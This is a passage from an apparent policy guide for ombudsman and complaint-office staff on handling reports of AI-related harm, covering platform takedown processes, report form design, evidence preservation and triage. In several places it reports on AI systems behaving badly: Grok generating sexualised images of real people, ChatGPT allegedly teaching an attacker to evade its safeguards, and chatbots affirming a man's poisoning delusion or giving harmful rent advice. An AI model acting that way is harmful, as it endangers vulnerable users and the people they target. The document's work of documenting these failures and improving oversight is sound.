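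That is about 35 people a month nationwide, probably too few to cause a surge in complaints like the one in 2016. The Ombudsman instead learned of the problem from agency staff, who briefed the office in November 2024, and from the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare body, which raised concerns nine days later, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* notes that advocacy groups had been warning about the framework since it began. An ombudsman who waits for complaints to rise will miss faults of this size, so staff and charities need a way to report them too.

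This time the Ombudsman made a clear finding that the cancellations were unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) then followed up on how agencies were correcting them.

The Ombudsman is investigating complaints about a tool that helps decide how much funding older Australians get for their care, but not the algorithm itself, according to HelloCare (2026). The minister says human assessors remain central, while critics say the assessors only collect the data and the system determines the funding. An investigation limited to how officials handle complaints and explain decisions can't settle that dispute, and a similar limit in 2017 left the main fault in place.

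### What a caseworker should ask

These cases suggest five questions to ask about every contested decision, whether or not the complainant mentions a computer.

| Question | What to request | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did a system play a part? | Any score, match, ranking or flag on the file | A "no" from someone who hasn't checked |
| Which system, and what did it do? | Its name and version, the data it used and its instructions | A description of the policy, not the software |
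| Does the law allow that? | All legal advice, old and new | Advice that assumes a person decides |
| Who reviewed the result? | What the reviewer saw, and how often reviewers overrule the system | A review that finishes overnight |
| How many others did it affect? | Numbers of decisions, challenges and changed results | Nobody has counted |

Caseworkers may not be able to tell from an agency's website which automated tools it uses. The Australian Information Commissioner's office reviewed the websites of 23 agencies that the law allows to automate decisions and found that their disclosure could be clearer, according to RIMPA's *Automated Decision-Making and FOI* (2026). An ombudsman can build its own list of tools. The New South Wales Ombudsman found 275 automated decision tools in state agencies, according to Sinclair's *Report on Automated Decision Tools Calls for Curbs and Collaboration*.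 With such a list, a caseworker can check which tools an agency uses before questioning it.

New Zealand's Office of the Ombudsman advises agencies that they may need a clear record of the instructions they gave an automated system, because people there have a right to see the rules behind decisions that affect them. A caseworker should ask for the version of the instructions in use on the day of the decision, because the agency may have changed them since.

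The third question comes from both Australian cases. In 2017 the Ombudsman's staff noticed that the legal advice from Human Services was based on the assumption that a person was making each decision. This was a good point, and they needed to keep pressing it. A formal notice is warranted when a body's answers don't match its other documents.

A name on the file doesn't prove that anybody reviewed the decision. One woman in Glenn's report asked online for a reassessment and said she got a text message at 2 a.m. the next day confirming the debt. A specialist who later read her payslips cut the debt from $2,203.24 to $332.21. Ombudsmen can also check how often reviewers change a result. If reviewers changed two results in 10,000, either the system is extremely good or they are approving whatever it produces. Reading a few dozen files should show which.

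The last question turns a complaint into an investigation. If the body can't answer, the ombudsman can ask it to recheck a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody challenged.

The caseworker should first get payments restored for the woman whose benefits stopped, because she has rent to pay and an inquiry into the program could take a year. Before closing her file, the caseworker should open a second one on the program and keep it open until the office has found everyone else the program matched to the wrong person.

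## How platforms and AI companies handle reports from users

Platforms and AI companies can open their own records in seconds, while an ombudsman may wait weeks for the same records. But the companies judge most reports by their own rules, which few laws overrode until recently.

### From the report button to an appeal

Suppose someone uses AI to make a nude picture of a woman, and she finds it on social media and wants it removed. In *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) went through the process for reporting such pictures on seven platforms between February and May 2026. They studied the screens a victim sees, so their findings can't show how reviewers decide.

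All seven platforms have at least one way to report without an account, but some push people to log in. Google prompts users to sign in for faster help, and Snapchat warns that leaving out a username may limit its investigation. Snapchat also asks victims to report twice, once in the app and once on a web form.

Next she picks a policy category, and most of the apps let her choose only one.

| Platform | Category for an intimate image | What it says about timing |
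|---|---|---|
| Reddit | "Non-consensual intimate media" | No clear timeline |
| Snapchat | "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes" | No clear timeline |
| Google Search | "It shows a sexual image of me" | No clear timeline |
| Facebook, Instagram | Under "Bullying, harassment or abuse" or "Adult content" | "As quickly as possible" |
| X | Under "Private or Non-Consensual Content" | "A few days" |
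| TikTok | Under "Violence or abuse" or "Sexual content" | No clear timeline |

Snapchat's wording suggests that a real photo has leaked. A woman who never took one could reasonably choose the harassment option instead, and the reviewer might then look for threats in the caption and find none.

Software usually sorts reports before a person sees them. It can compare a reported picture with known copies, estimate whether it shows nudity and choose a queue for the report, and it may close some reports by itself. Human reviewers handle the rest. Several platforms invite victims to describe what happened but don't make clear whether a person will read the description.

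A reviewer can't tell from a nude image whether the person in it consented. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, accepts any one of three signs that they didn't: a vengeful caption, outside evidence such as a police record, or a report from the person pictured. Google requires the person to meet all of its conditions, including that nobody is currently paying them for the content. Meta's rule is easier on victims because their own report is enough to show that they didn't consent.

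The platform then removes the picture, restricts the account that posted it, or does nothing. While TikTok and X decide, they hide the picture from the woman who reported it but leave it up for everyone else, so she may think it has been removed.

The platform should then notify the user of its decision. In a 2022 study by Refuge, which Harlan and colleagues cite, over half of those who reported intimate image abuse to a platform got no response, and 41% reported content more than three times to try to get one. Failing to respond also distorts the platform's own figures, because a user can end up reporting the same picture four times.

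The last step is an appeal, either by the woman who reported the picture if it stays up or by the person who posted it if it comes down. EU law requires most platforms to offer appeals to both sides, but the new US law on intimate images doesn't require them for either.

### Hosts and model makers

A platform that only hosts a harmful picture has little left to do once it removes the picture and its copies. Deleting a chatbot's harmful answer does much less, because the model can give the same answer to someone else. A report about a system's own output therefore has to reach the people who can change the system, as well as whoever handles the individual account.

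The companies behind the leading chatbots have built their reporting channels mostly for users. In 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all had a thumbs-down button under each answer, which sent the company the answer and any comment the user added. Other people could report content to OpenAI through a web form, email Anthropic's safety team, or submit a legal complaint to Google through a form. All of these channels work best for someone who has access to the harmful answer. A man who thinks his neighbours are poisoning him won't press thumbs-down on a chatbot that agrees with him, and a sister who wants to report it may never have seen the conversation.

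On X, the host and the model maker are part of the same business. Users can ask the chatbot Grok in a public reply to edit somebody's photo, and Grok posts the result in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok in February and March 2026 and examined some 50,000 in which it had made an image. In about 3% of these, roughly 1,500, Grok made a sexualised image of a real person without their consent. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals. The researchers couldn't load the images in another 1,436 conversations. X may have removed some of those images, so the true share could be a little higher.

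Users often got abusive images from Grok by asking for small edits. In 60% of the abusive conversations they asked for more revealing clothes, and in 42% for less clothing or more nudity (many asked for both). A reviewer who sees only the reported post could easily miss the requests that led to it. If X handles the report only as a host, it deletes the post, but Grok can still make another. X can do more than an ordinary host because it can also see who asked for the image and which request got past Grok's safeguards.

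### The same pictures in two categories

An experiment on X in 2024, before the current US law, shows how much the category can matter. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, used AI to make nude pictures of five women who don't exist, then used face recognition and reverse-image searches to check that the pictures resembled no real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, making 50 posts.

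Other accounts, posing as the women, then reported the posts. They reported 25 as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, and the other 25 under X's policy on non-consensual nudity. The copyright reports began "I own the copyright to this photo", and the nudity reports began "This is a photo of me". Both asked X to remove the picture immediately, and the copyright form also required some extra legal text.

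X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average. It removed none of the other 25 in three weeks. It temporarily suspended the five accounts reported for copyright and took no action against the other five, although its policy called for permanent suspension.

X removed all the copies of each woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals were probably closer to five separate decisions. Even so, if five of ten such decisions led to removal and the category made no difference, all five would fall in the copyright group by chance only about once in 250 times. The posts averaged about eight views each, and X might have reacted differently to a picture that thousands of people had seen. But X removed the copyright posts even though they had just as few views.

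The most likely explanation is that copyright notices have legal force. A platform that ignores a valid one can lose its protection against lawsuits over what its users post, whereas nobody outside X enforced its nudity policy. In a trial run, X wrote back to ask for more details when a copyright notice was too short, but the nudity reports got no response. Li told Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't". That describes what happened on X, but one experiment on one platform can't prove it about platforms in general.

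Copyright is a poor remedy for most victims of AI-made images. The copyright in a photo normally belongs to whoever took it, and a victim probably owns no copyright in a fake that somebody else generated. X also passes the complainant's name, email address and street address to the person who posted the picture, who may be a stalker or a former partner.

### The Take It Down Act

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act, a US law enacted in May 2025, has required platforms to remove an intimate image, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of. The law applies to sites and apps that mainly host users' content and to those that regularly publish such images.

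Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists what a valid request must contain:

- a signature, which can be electronic, from the person in the image or someone authorised to act for them
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual
- contact details.

The victim doesn't have to prove who made the image or show that she went to the police, but she does need to use the right form. If she uses the ordinary report button, chooses "harassment" and signs nothing, the platform could argue that the 48 hours never started. In *One Year After the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), RAINN, an American support organisation for survivors of sexual violence, announces a guide with links to each major platform's form. Intake clerks anywhere could use it to find the right one.

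The FTC's September alert, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), tells people to complain at TakeItDown.ftc.gov if the platform has not removed the image or responded within 48 hours. The FTC (2026) also accepts complaints there about platforms that have no removal process. These complaints are much easier to classify than the chatbot complaints that the FTC filed under "Other-Other", because staff can establish whether the request was valid, when the platform received it and whether the image is still there without working out what an AI system did.

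According to a law firm's client alert, *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, the FTC's chairman told platforms to give every request an identifying number, tell people the outcome and explain any refusal. These instructions go further than the text of the law. The number would be especially useful because the victim, the platform and the FTC could use it to check that they are discussing the same picture.

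A platform can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If each of the 25 reports that X ignored in 2024 had counted as a violation, the maximum would have been about $1.3 million. That is a small sum for a large platform, but ignoring thousands of requests could be very expensive.

The FTC's first public targets were 12 small "nudify" sites, which make nude pictures out of ordinary photos. It sent them warning letters on 20 May, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). In its letter, the FTC (2026) said that staff had found potential violations, including the lack of any way to request removal, though this was not a formal finding. It gave the companies 48 hours to get in touch. The portal had opened the day before, so staff had probably found most of these sites themselves.

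Orrick's list of enforcement steps up to mid-June also includes two arrests by federal prosecutors in New York, but no fine or lawsuit against a platform. The FTC doesn't appear to have published how many complaints the portal has received, and the law doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the 48-hour rule is working.

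Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2024 experiment since the rule took effect. The closest thing is Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, which reviewed 16 platforms between 12 and 19 May and found some way to report a sexual deepfake on all except Apple. That is encouraging, but X also had a form in 2024, so having a form doesn't show that a platform acts on reports.

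Repeating the study would also be harder now, because a valid request needs a signature and a good-faith statement, which researchers posing as an invented woman can't honestly give. Independent auditors could instead take a random sample of a platform's numbered requests and compare the time of each request with the time of removal.

The law may do little about sites whose operators never meant to cooperate. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three forums where people share sexual deepfakes. Posting didn't fall after Congress passed the bill and a large deepfake site shut down, and the researchers saw no sign that the forums were removing anything. But their data end in September 2025, more than seven months before the removal rule applied.

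The law also leaves out some of the harms described above. It covers nudity and sexual acts, so a picture that puts a woman in a bunny suit probably doesn't qualify. Harlan and colleagues point out that it is unclear what duties companies have if their tools make such images but they don't host users' content. The law also doesn't cover the case of the man with the poisoning delusion. How a company handles a report about what its chatbot told him still depends on its own policy, as the handling of nudity reports on X did in 2024.

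### False requests

Platforms that must remove pictures quickly will also remove some that should have stayed up. Someone could sign a false request to get rid of a rival's lawful content or an embarrassing news photo. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for victims of intimate image abuse, warned that the law has no safeguards against false complaints. The law also protects platforms that remove lawful content in good faith, so the person who posted it may have no remedy.

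Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. A platform risks a $53,088 penalty for wrongly leaving a picture up, but usually faces none for wrongly removing one. Pfefferkorn expects people to use the law against trans people, sex workers who post their own images, and political speech.

Harlan and colleagues argue that platforms should remove reported pictures first and check them afterwards. A lawful picture can go back up after a few days, but a victim can't make people forget an image they have seen or get back the copies they saved. That seems right for a nude picture of a private person, but it is less convincing for a news photo in the week before an election, or for a sex worker who loses a week's income whenever someone reports her.

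The answer also depends on a good appeal process, which Harlan and colleagues want but the law doesn't require. Under copyright law, the person who posted the material can send a counter-notice, and the platform can restore it unless the complainant goes to court. That procedure wouldn't suit intimate images, because victims would have to sue to keep them down. But a platform could tell the poster why the picture came down, have a person review any objection within a day or two, and limit requests from people who repeatedly sign false ones. It would also learn how common false requests are, which is essential for judging the argument.

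### When to tell the police

Sometimes a company has to decide whether to make a report itself. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The victims included pupils at the local school and relatives of the attacker.

OpenAI said after the attack that its monitoring had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025, over conversations about violence. Staff reviewed the account and closed it. They considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the case did not meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack, and then discovered that the attacker had opened a second account.

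Several lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by a veteran political strategist, overruled recommendations to alert the police (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies this. British Columbia has also sued the company over the failure to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The province's suit accuses OpenAI of never delivering the reforms it promised (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

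The Tumbler Ridge case looks like harm by a person using AI, but the system's output may have contributed. A journalist who obtained some of the conversations found that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

After the attack, OpenAI lowered its threshold for referring users to law enforcement. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before staff can refer the case. The company said that under the new rules it would have reported the account it closed in June. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), but gave no breakdown that would show how many of those people were dangerous. OpenAI also plans to make ChatGPT give less detail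 about past mass attacks and answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs.

One argument against a lower threshold is that attackers are so rare that most referrals would be mistaken. Suppose that monitoring flags 10,000 accounts in a year for violent talk, and ten of them belong to people planning an attack. If reviewers refer nine of those ten and only 5% of the rest, the police get about 508 names, of which about 499 belong to people who aren't planning an attack. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would have the same problem. The people wrongly referred would include novelists, people with intrusive thoughts and teenagers showing off. Some would have armed officers at the door. Others would hear about it and stop telling a chatbot, or anyone else, that they sometimes think about hurting people.

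That is a serious drawback, and it rules out sending the police every violent conversation. But "credible and imminent" is a hard test for a company to apply, because its staff see only the chats. Police in British Columbia had been to the attacker's home before over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns from it and later returned them. An officer who knew that might have interpreted the same conversations very differently.

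A reasonable middle course is for a trained reviewer to check every account that staff close over violence, since the concern was serious enough to close it. The reviewer should decide whether to tell the police and write down why. Nobody responsible for the company's public image should be able to overrule that decision. Most of these cases would still go no further, so the police would get a few conversations, each with an explanation, rather than thousands of unexplained ones.

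Reports from outsiders would also help, because a parent or classmate may know about a gun, a grudge or a date that never comes up in the chat. A form that lets them name a person they are worried about would give the reviewer some of that information.

### What monitors miss

OpenAI's monitoring did detect the Tumbler Ridge account, but other failures go unnoticed until a person complains. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents in Microsoft's cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. As mentioned earlier, people reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services.

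"People" here includes both Microsoft's engineers and its customers. Most of the incidents were problems such as slow responses and failed deployments. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for older kinds of software. Microsoft's monitors have probably improved since then.

The study's more useful finding is that monitors miss bad answers from a model. They are good at counting requests that time out or return an error, but a request that gets a bad answer has technically succeeded. Users often spotted these cases. The AI monitors also raised more false alarms, 11.0% against 3.8%, and making them more sensitive would have raised even more.

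AI companies also use other monitors to detect dangerous content. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that check messages as they come in, slower checks on the messages those filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. These monitors can catch a request for bomb instructions. They would have been unlikely to flag the conversation in which ChatGPT allegedly told Klaus Elmfelt Aerenlund that he could stop paying rent, because it would have looked like a polite discussion of tenancy law. The harm came months later, when he lost his flat, and only he or someone close to him could have told OpenAI about it.

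Such a report still has to reach the right team. At Microsoft, AI incidents took about 70% longer to bring under control than other incidents. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to reports filed by people, which often went to the wrong team first. If a support agent at OpenAI filed Aerenlund's report as a complaint about answer quality, the staff who could change how ChatGPT handles legal questions might never see it.

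## Designing the report form and its categories

Staff can send a report to the right team only if its record shows what part AI played. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) now tries to record this. Its report on 2025 is the first in the center's nearly 25-year history to include a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. IC3's AI category mostly covers harm caused by people using AI, especially fraud. The three report forms compared below also cover harm caused by an AI system's own output or decision.

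### What the FBI counted

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints out of 1,008,597, or 2.2%. Reported losses in these complaints were about $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total.

IC3 first assigns each complaint one of 26 crime types, such as investment fraud or extortion. Analysts can then add descriptors, which are extra labels for things like cryptocurrency and, since 2025, AI. A complaint counts as "AI Related" if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", whether or not anyone has established that the criminal used AI.

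Making AI a separate label was a good choice. Each complaint can have only one crime type, so if AI had been a crime type, 1,764 extortion complaints would have been missing from the extortion figures. Analysts can also use the label to compare groups. For example, people aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses.

The count is probably too low, because victims often can't tell that AI was involved. A good voice clone sounds like the victim's daughter, and a romance scammer's messages may look the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. Many victims don't even notice the scam. The FBI's Operation Level Up contacts people caught up in cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78% of the 3,780 it reached in 2025 didn't know they were being scammed, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*.

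People lost $8.6 billion to investment scams, and AI-related complaints account for $632 million of that. The FBI takes this gap as proof that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap doesn't prove it, because many of the other scams may not have used AI.

The count also includes some complaints that it shouldn't. Someone who puts money into a fake "AI trading robot" will mention AI, even if the scammer used only a website. So will someone who writes that ChatGPT advised them to contact the FBI. Some people also file twice. The count probably misses more cases than it wrongly includes, but the FBI would have to re-read a sample of complaints to find out.

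The FBI's breakdown of AI-related complaints by crime type is also incomplete. Its rows add up to only 13,496 complaints, which leaves out 40% of the total. The equivalent table for all complaints leaves out 24%, and the FBI doesn't explain either gap. Anyone who used the AI breakdown to decide which AI crimes matter most would be working from three fifths of the complaints.

The Consumer Federation of America estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure. The federation's estimates for all online crime and for cryptocurrency are also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have used one multiplier for everything. That multiplier may account for people who never report a loss, but not for those who report one without mentioning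 AI.

### Three forms compared

The OECD's framework lists items that any country could include in its form. Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible criteria from four existing frameworks and kept 29. Most of these appeared in at least three of the four, and the rest filled important gaps. The template by Sidhu and colleagues is a complete form that a regulator could print and use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an online form that can send one report to several AI companies, security bodies and incident databases at once.

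| | OECD framework | Template | FLARE-AI | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 29 items, 7 mandatory | 30 items, 17 mandatory | 17 to 30 items, 6 mandatory | |
| Anonymous reports | No | No | Yes | |
| Time | Timeline of the incident | Start, detection and end | Date of the report; other details optional | The public, roughly |
| Harm | Type, severity and groups affected | Type, who was affected and how | Type, with separate severity for individuals and society | The public describes it, staff classify it |
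| System | Context of use, autonomy, links to other systems | Name and version mandatory, architecture optional | Name, with "unknown" allowed | The public names the product, the company supplies the rest |
| Cause | Direct or contributing, with types such as misuse and overreliance | Suspected factors mandatory | Optional | Staff, then the company |

A distressed member of the public would struggle most with the template. It requires a first name and surname but makes contact details optional, so an office could know who someone is but be unable to reach them. It lets people mark a date as "unknown" but has no such option for the model's version, which most users never see. It also includes a question about when the system returned to normal functioning. That would be hard to answer for the chatbot that agreed with a man that his neighbours were poisoning him, because as far as its maker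 knew, it may have been functioning normally at the time.

These questions are reasonable to ask an engineer at an AI company, and the template is meant for developers as well as users. Sidhu and colleagues want first reports to ask only for what people can reasonably provide, and follow-up reports under the same number to add the rest. This is sensible, but 17 mandatory items are too many to ask of a frightened relative.

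FLARE-AI is easier to use. It first asks whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intentions could exploit the problem, and whether child sexual abuse material is involved. It then shows only the questions that apply. But the people who tested it by filing real reports were security researchers, so nobody yet knows how well it works for someone in a crisis.

Longpre and colleagues also audited 12 existing reporting systems, including the OECD's framework. The systems had between 7 and 53 fields, of which 4 to about 20 were mandatory. Only three accepted anonymous reports. AI developers said that to fix a problem they needed to know the model, its version, how the person reached it (through a website or another company's app, for example) and the person's location. Of these details, most systems had a proper field only for the model's name.

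Longer forms don't solve this, because the person reporting often doesn't have the information. Researchers consulted for the project doubted that users could know whether training data or hidden instructions had caused a problem. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* introduces the framework with the case of a woman deceived by a deepfake of Brad Pitt. A victim like her can hand over the messages and say how much she paid, but she can't name the model that made the pictures.

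### A form in two parts

The office should therefore ask the public very little and have its own staff fill in the rest. Five questions are enough for the public part:

1. What happened? Start wherever you like.
2. Did it happen to you or to someone else?
3. Is it still going on?
4. Which app, website, company or office was involved? "Not sure" is fine.
5. May we contact you? If so, how, and when is it safe?

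Only the first question needs to be mandatory. The second lets relatives report, and IC3's form does the same by asking whether the person filing was the one affected. The fifth question asks about safety because an abusive partner may read the victim's messages.

None of the five questions mentions AI. If the form asked whether AI was involved, the woman whose benefits stopped would probably answer "no", and a clerk might then rule it out. If she names the benefits office, staff can find out which software it uses. Staff who speak to the person making a report can still ask whether they suspect AI and, more usefully, why.

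Staff fill in the second part. The last column shows what they might enter after the sister of the man with the poisoning delusion reports his case.

| Staff field | Options | Entry for the brother |
|---|---|---|
| AI flag | Yes, possibly, no, unknown | Yes |
| Part AI played | Output, decision, person using AI, only mentioned, unknown | Output |
| Kind of harm | Physical, psychological, financial, discrimination, privacy, reputation, environmental, other | Physical and psychological |
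| Model and version | Text, or unknown | Name of the chatbot; version unknown |
| Confidence in each entry | Known, estimated, unknown | Harm known; AI's part estimated |

The AI flag should stay at "unknown" until someone has reviewed the report. If it starts at "no", every report where a busy clerk skips the field becomes evidence that AI was not involved. "Possibly" is for cases with some sign of AI, such as when a mother heard her daughter's voice on the phone while the daughter was sitting in class. "No" means that staff have a reason to rule AI out.

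"Yes" means only that AI was involved, not that it caused the harm. Staff mark AI's part in the brother's case as "estimated" because they have only his sister's word for what the chatbot told him. They can change the entry to "known" once they have read the chat log.

The option "only mentioned" lets staff record that the complaint about the fake AI trading robot refers to AI and still set the flag to "no". IC3's single label doesn't allow this.

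### Harm and cause in separate fields

Many forms put harms and causes in one list, with options like "deepfake", "lost money" and "chatbot". Someone who lost money to a deepfake has to choose one, so the office learns the harm or the cause, but not both.

Separate fields also keep the form short. The staff part has eight kinds of harm and three main ways AI can cause it. A single list would need 24 options to cover every combination, while two fields need 11 in total. Staff can also tick more than one harm, as they did for the brother.

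The answers about harm and cause also change at different times. Staff often know on the first day that a woman has lost her income, but may learn months later that software stopped it. With separate fields, they can correct the cause without changing the harm entry. They should keep the old entry for the cause, with its date, so that an analyst can see whether a sudden rise in AI cases comes from new harm or from corrections to old records.

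Sidhu and colleagues describe some existing classification schemes that sort incidents by the harm done and others that sort them by what went wrong, and they note that a database can use both. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes of each type, but its editors haven't applied any of them to every incident. This is a reason to limit the number of fields, because an office that has coded only half its records can't count anything reliably. Five staff fields should be manageable.

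Staff shouldn't record the technical cause, such as bad training data or a weak safety filter, because they would be guessing, and analysts might later mistake the guesses for findings. The company can supply this information in a follow-up report, and staff should record the company as the source because it has an interest in the answer.

The list of harms should stay the same for years, while the names of products and models go in a text field. In an example from Sidhu and colleagues, a list of AI methods drawn up before transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, would leave most current incidents under "other".

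### Keeping the evidence

The conversation is usually the best evidence of what a chatbot told someone, but it can be gone by the time anyone asks for it. Disappearing messages are lost first, as the Snapchat pictures in Louisiana were. Temporary chats may be lost next, along with posts and accounts that a platform removes, sometimes because the victim reported them. Victims and relatives also delete evidence. A sister who finds her brother's conversations about poison may want to delete his account at once, which could destroy the only copy he can reach.

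The company may keep its own records longer, but how long depends on the company and the account's settings. Staff should assume they have only days and ask the company to preserve the records without waiting to finish classifying the report.

A useful log contains the person's prompts as well as the system's replies, with dates, times and the time zone. A screenshot is quick but often cuts off the time and the earlier messages, so an export of the whole conversation is better if the product allows it. Staff also need the username or email address of the account and a link to the conversation. FLARE-AI has an optional field for a session identifier, a code that helps the developer find the right log.

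Exact times matter because companies often change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The person reporting may know only that they used ChatGPT one evening in May. With the account and the time, the company should be able to work out which version they used.

The person reporting should keep the original records. IC3 tells people to store chat transcripts and similar records safely in case an investigator asks for them. That way, they also don't have to send months of private conversation to an office that may never need it.

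Asking a company to preserve records is different from asking to see them, and it is easier to agree to. The letter should identify the account and the dates, and list what to keep:

- conversations, including deleted ones
- files the person uploaded and anything the system made
- saved memories and settings
- the model version
- any warnings from the company's safety monitors.

It could end with "Please keep these records until we write again. We are not asking you to send them to us now." Staff should ask for written confirmation and record its date in the file.

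A company may ignore such a letter from a private person, so it is better if the office sends it. In the United States, a government body seeking a court order can require providers of electronic communications to keep existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if it asks again. A chatbot company might dispute that this law applies to it. In the EU, people can demand a copy of their own data and ask a company not to erase data they need for a legal claim.

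The office also has to limit what it collects. A chat log may contain a person's medical history and accusations against neighbours who have done nothing wrong. Staff can begin with the messages from around the time of the harm and ask for more only if those don't settle the question. Few people should have access to the log, and the system should record who opens it. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which sensitive details could still be recovered from anonymised data. When the office shares its findings, it should include the staff fields but not the log.

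Child sexual abuse material needs a separate route, because even sending it as evidence can be a crime. Only one of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues audited gave any guidance on this. FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start, stops any report that involves it and directs the person to the proper authorities. Some of the child safety experts Longpre and colleagues consulted said that an overly detailed written description can also be a problem. A public office should connect the person directly to a specialist, because a child whose report is stopped may not try a second form.

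### Estimating how many cases the flag missed

Staff will still overlook AI in some reports. The office can estimate how many by re-reading a random sample of unflagged reports. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose an office has 50,000 unflagged reports. Staff pick 500 at random, read each one in full and find 10 that involved AI. That is 2% of the sample, and 2% of 50,000 is 1,000, so the office has probably missed about 1,000 AI cases.

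Another sample of 500 might have contained 6 such reports, or 15. A 95% interval shows how much difference this could make. It comes from a method that captures the true figure in about 95 of every 100 samples. The Wilson formula works well when the share is small:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share found (0.02), n is the sample size (500) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 1.1% to 3.6%, or roughly 550 to 1,800 missed reports. The office should publish this range with the estimate. If staff read 2,000 reports and again found 2%, the range would narrow to about 740 to 1,360, but at five minutes a report the reading would take 167 hours instead of 42.

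The office should check the flagged reports in the same way. If staff re-read 200 of 1,500 flagged reports and find that AI was involved in 160 of them, or 80%, then about 1,200 of the flags are correct. Adding the 1,000 missed cases gives a total of about 2,200, with a range of roughly 1,700 to 3,000. The original count of 1,500 was therefore too low, even though a fifth of the flags were wrong.

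IC3 could do this too. It has 986,233 complaints without the AI label. If 2% of those involved AI, IC3 missed almost 20,000 cases, nearly as many as it found. The 2% comes from the invented example, but a few analysts could find the real figure in a week or two.

Some of the 500 reports will be unclear. If staff mark 10 as "yes" and another 15 as "possibly", the estimate ranges from 1,000 missed cases (if none of the 15 involved AI) to 2,500 (if all of them did). The office should give both numbers.

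Re-reading reports can identify AI involvement only where the text contains some sign of it. To count cases like that of the woman whose benefits stopped, the office has to ask the organisations that made the decisions whether they used AI. The Financial Ombudsman Service could do this for refused loans.

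## Deciding what to read first when reports pile up

An office needs to set priorities only when it can't read every report on the day it arrives. If reports wait a week, some people will be much worse off by the time anyone reads theirs. This is true whether the harm came from an AI system's output or decision or from a person using AI. AI also increases the number of reports, because more people now use it to write complaints, most of them about problems unrelated to AI.

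### Five questions for every report

Staff can score each report from 0 to 2 on five questions, counting anything they don't know as 1.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How severe is the harm? | Inconvenience, or a loss the person can absorb | Serious loss of money, home, job or reputation | Danger to life or health, or sexual abuse |
| Is it continuing? | No | It could start again | Yes |
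| Will a week's wait make it harder to undo? | No, or it's already too late | Somewhat | Yes |
| How many people are exposed? | Probably one | A group | Possibly thousands |
| How vulnerable is the person? | No sign of it | Some difficulty, such as debt or illness | A child, or an adult who can't protect themselves |

The third question is about the effect of waiting, because harm that nobody can undo isn't always urgent. If a man sent his savings to a scammer three months ago, the money is probably gone, and reading his report today rather than next week makes little difference to him. If he sent it this morning, his bank may still be able to stop the transfer.

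Here are the scores for four invented reports.

| Report | Severity | Continuing | Waiting | Exposed | Vulnerable | Total | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot agreed with a man that his neighbours are poisoning him, and he has stopped eating | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | None |
| Boys are passing round a faked nude picture of a girl at their school | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 | None |
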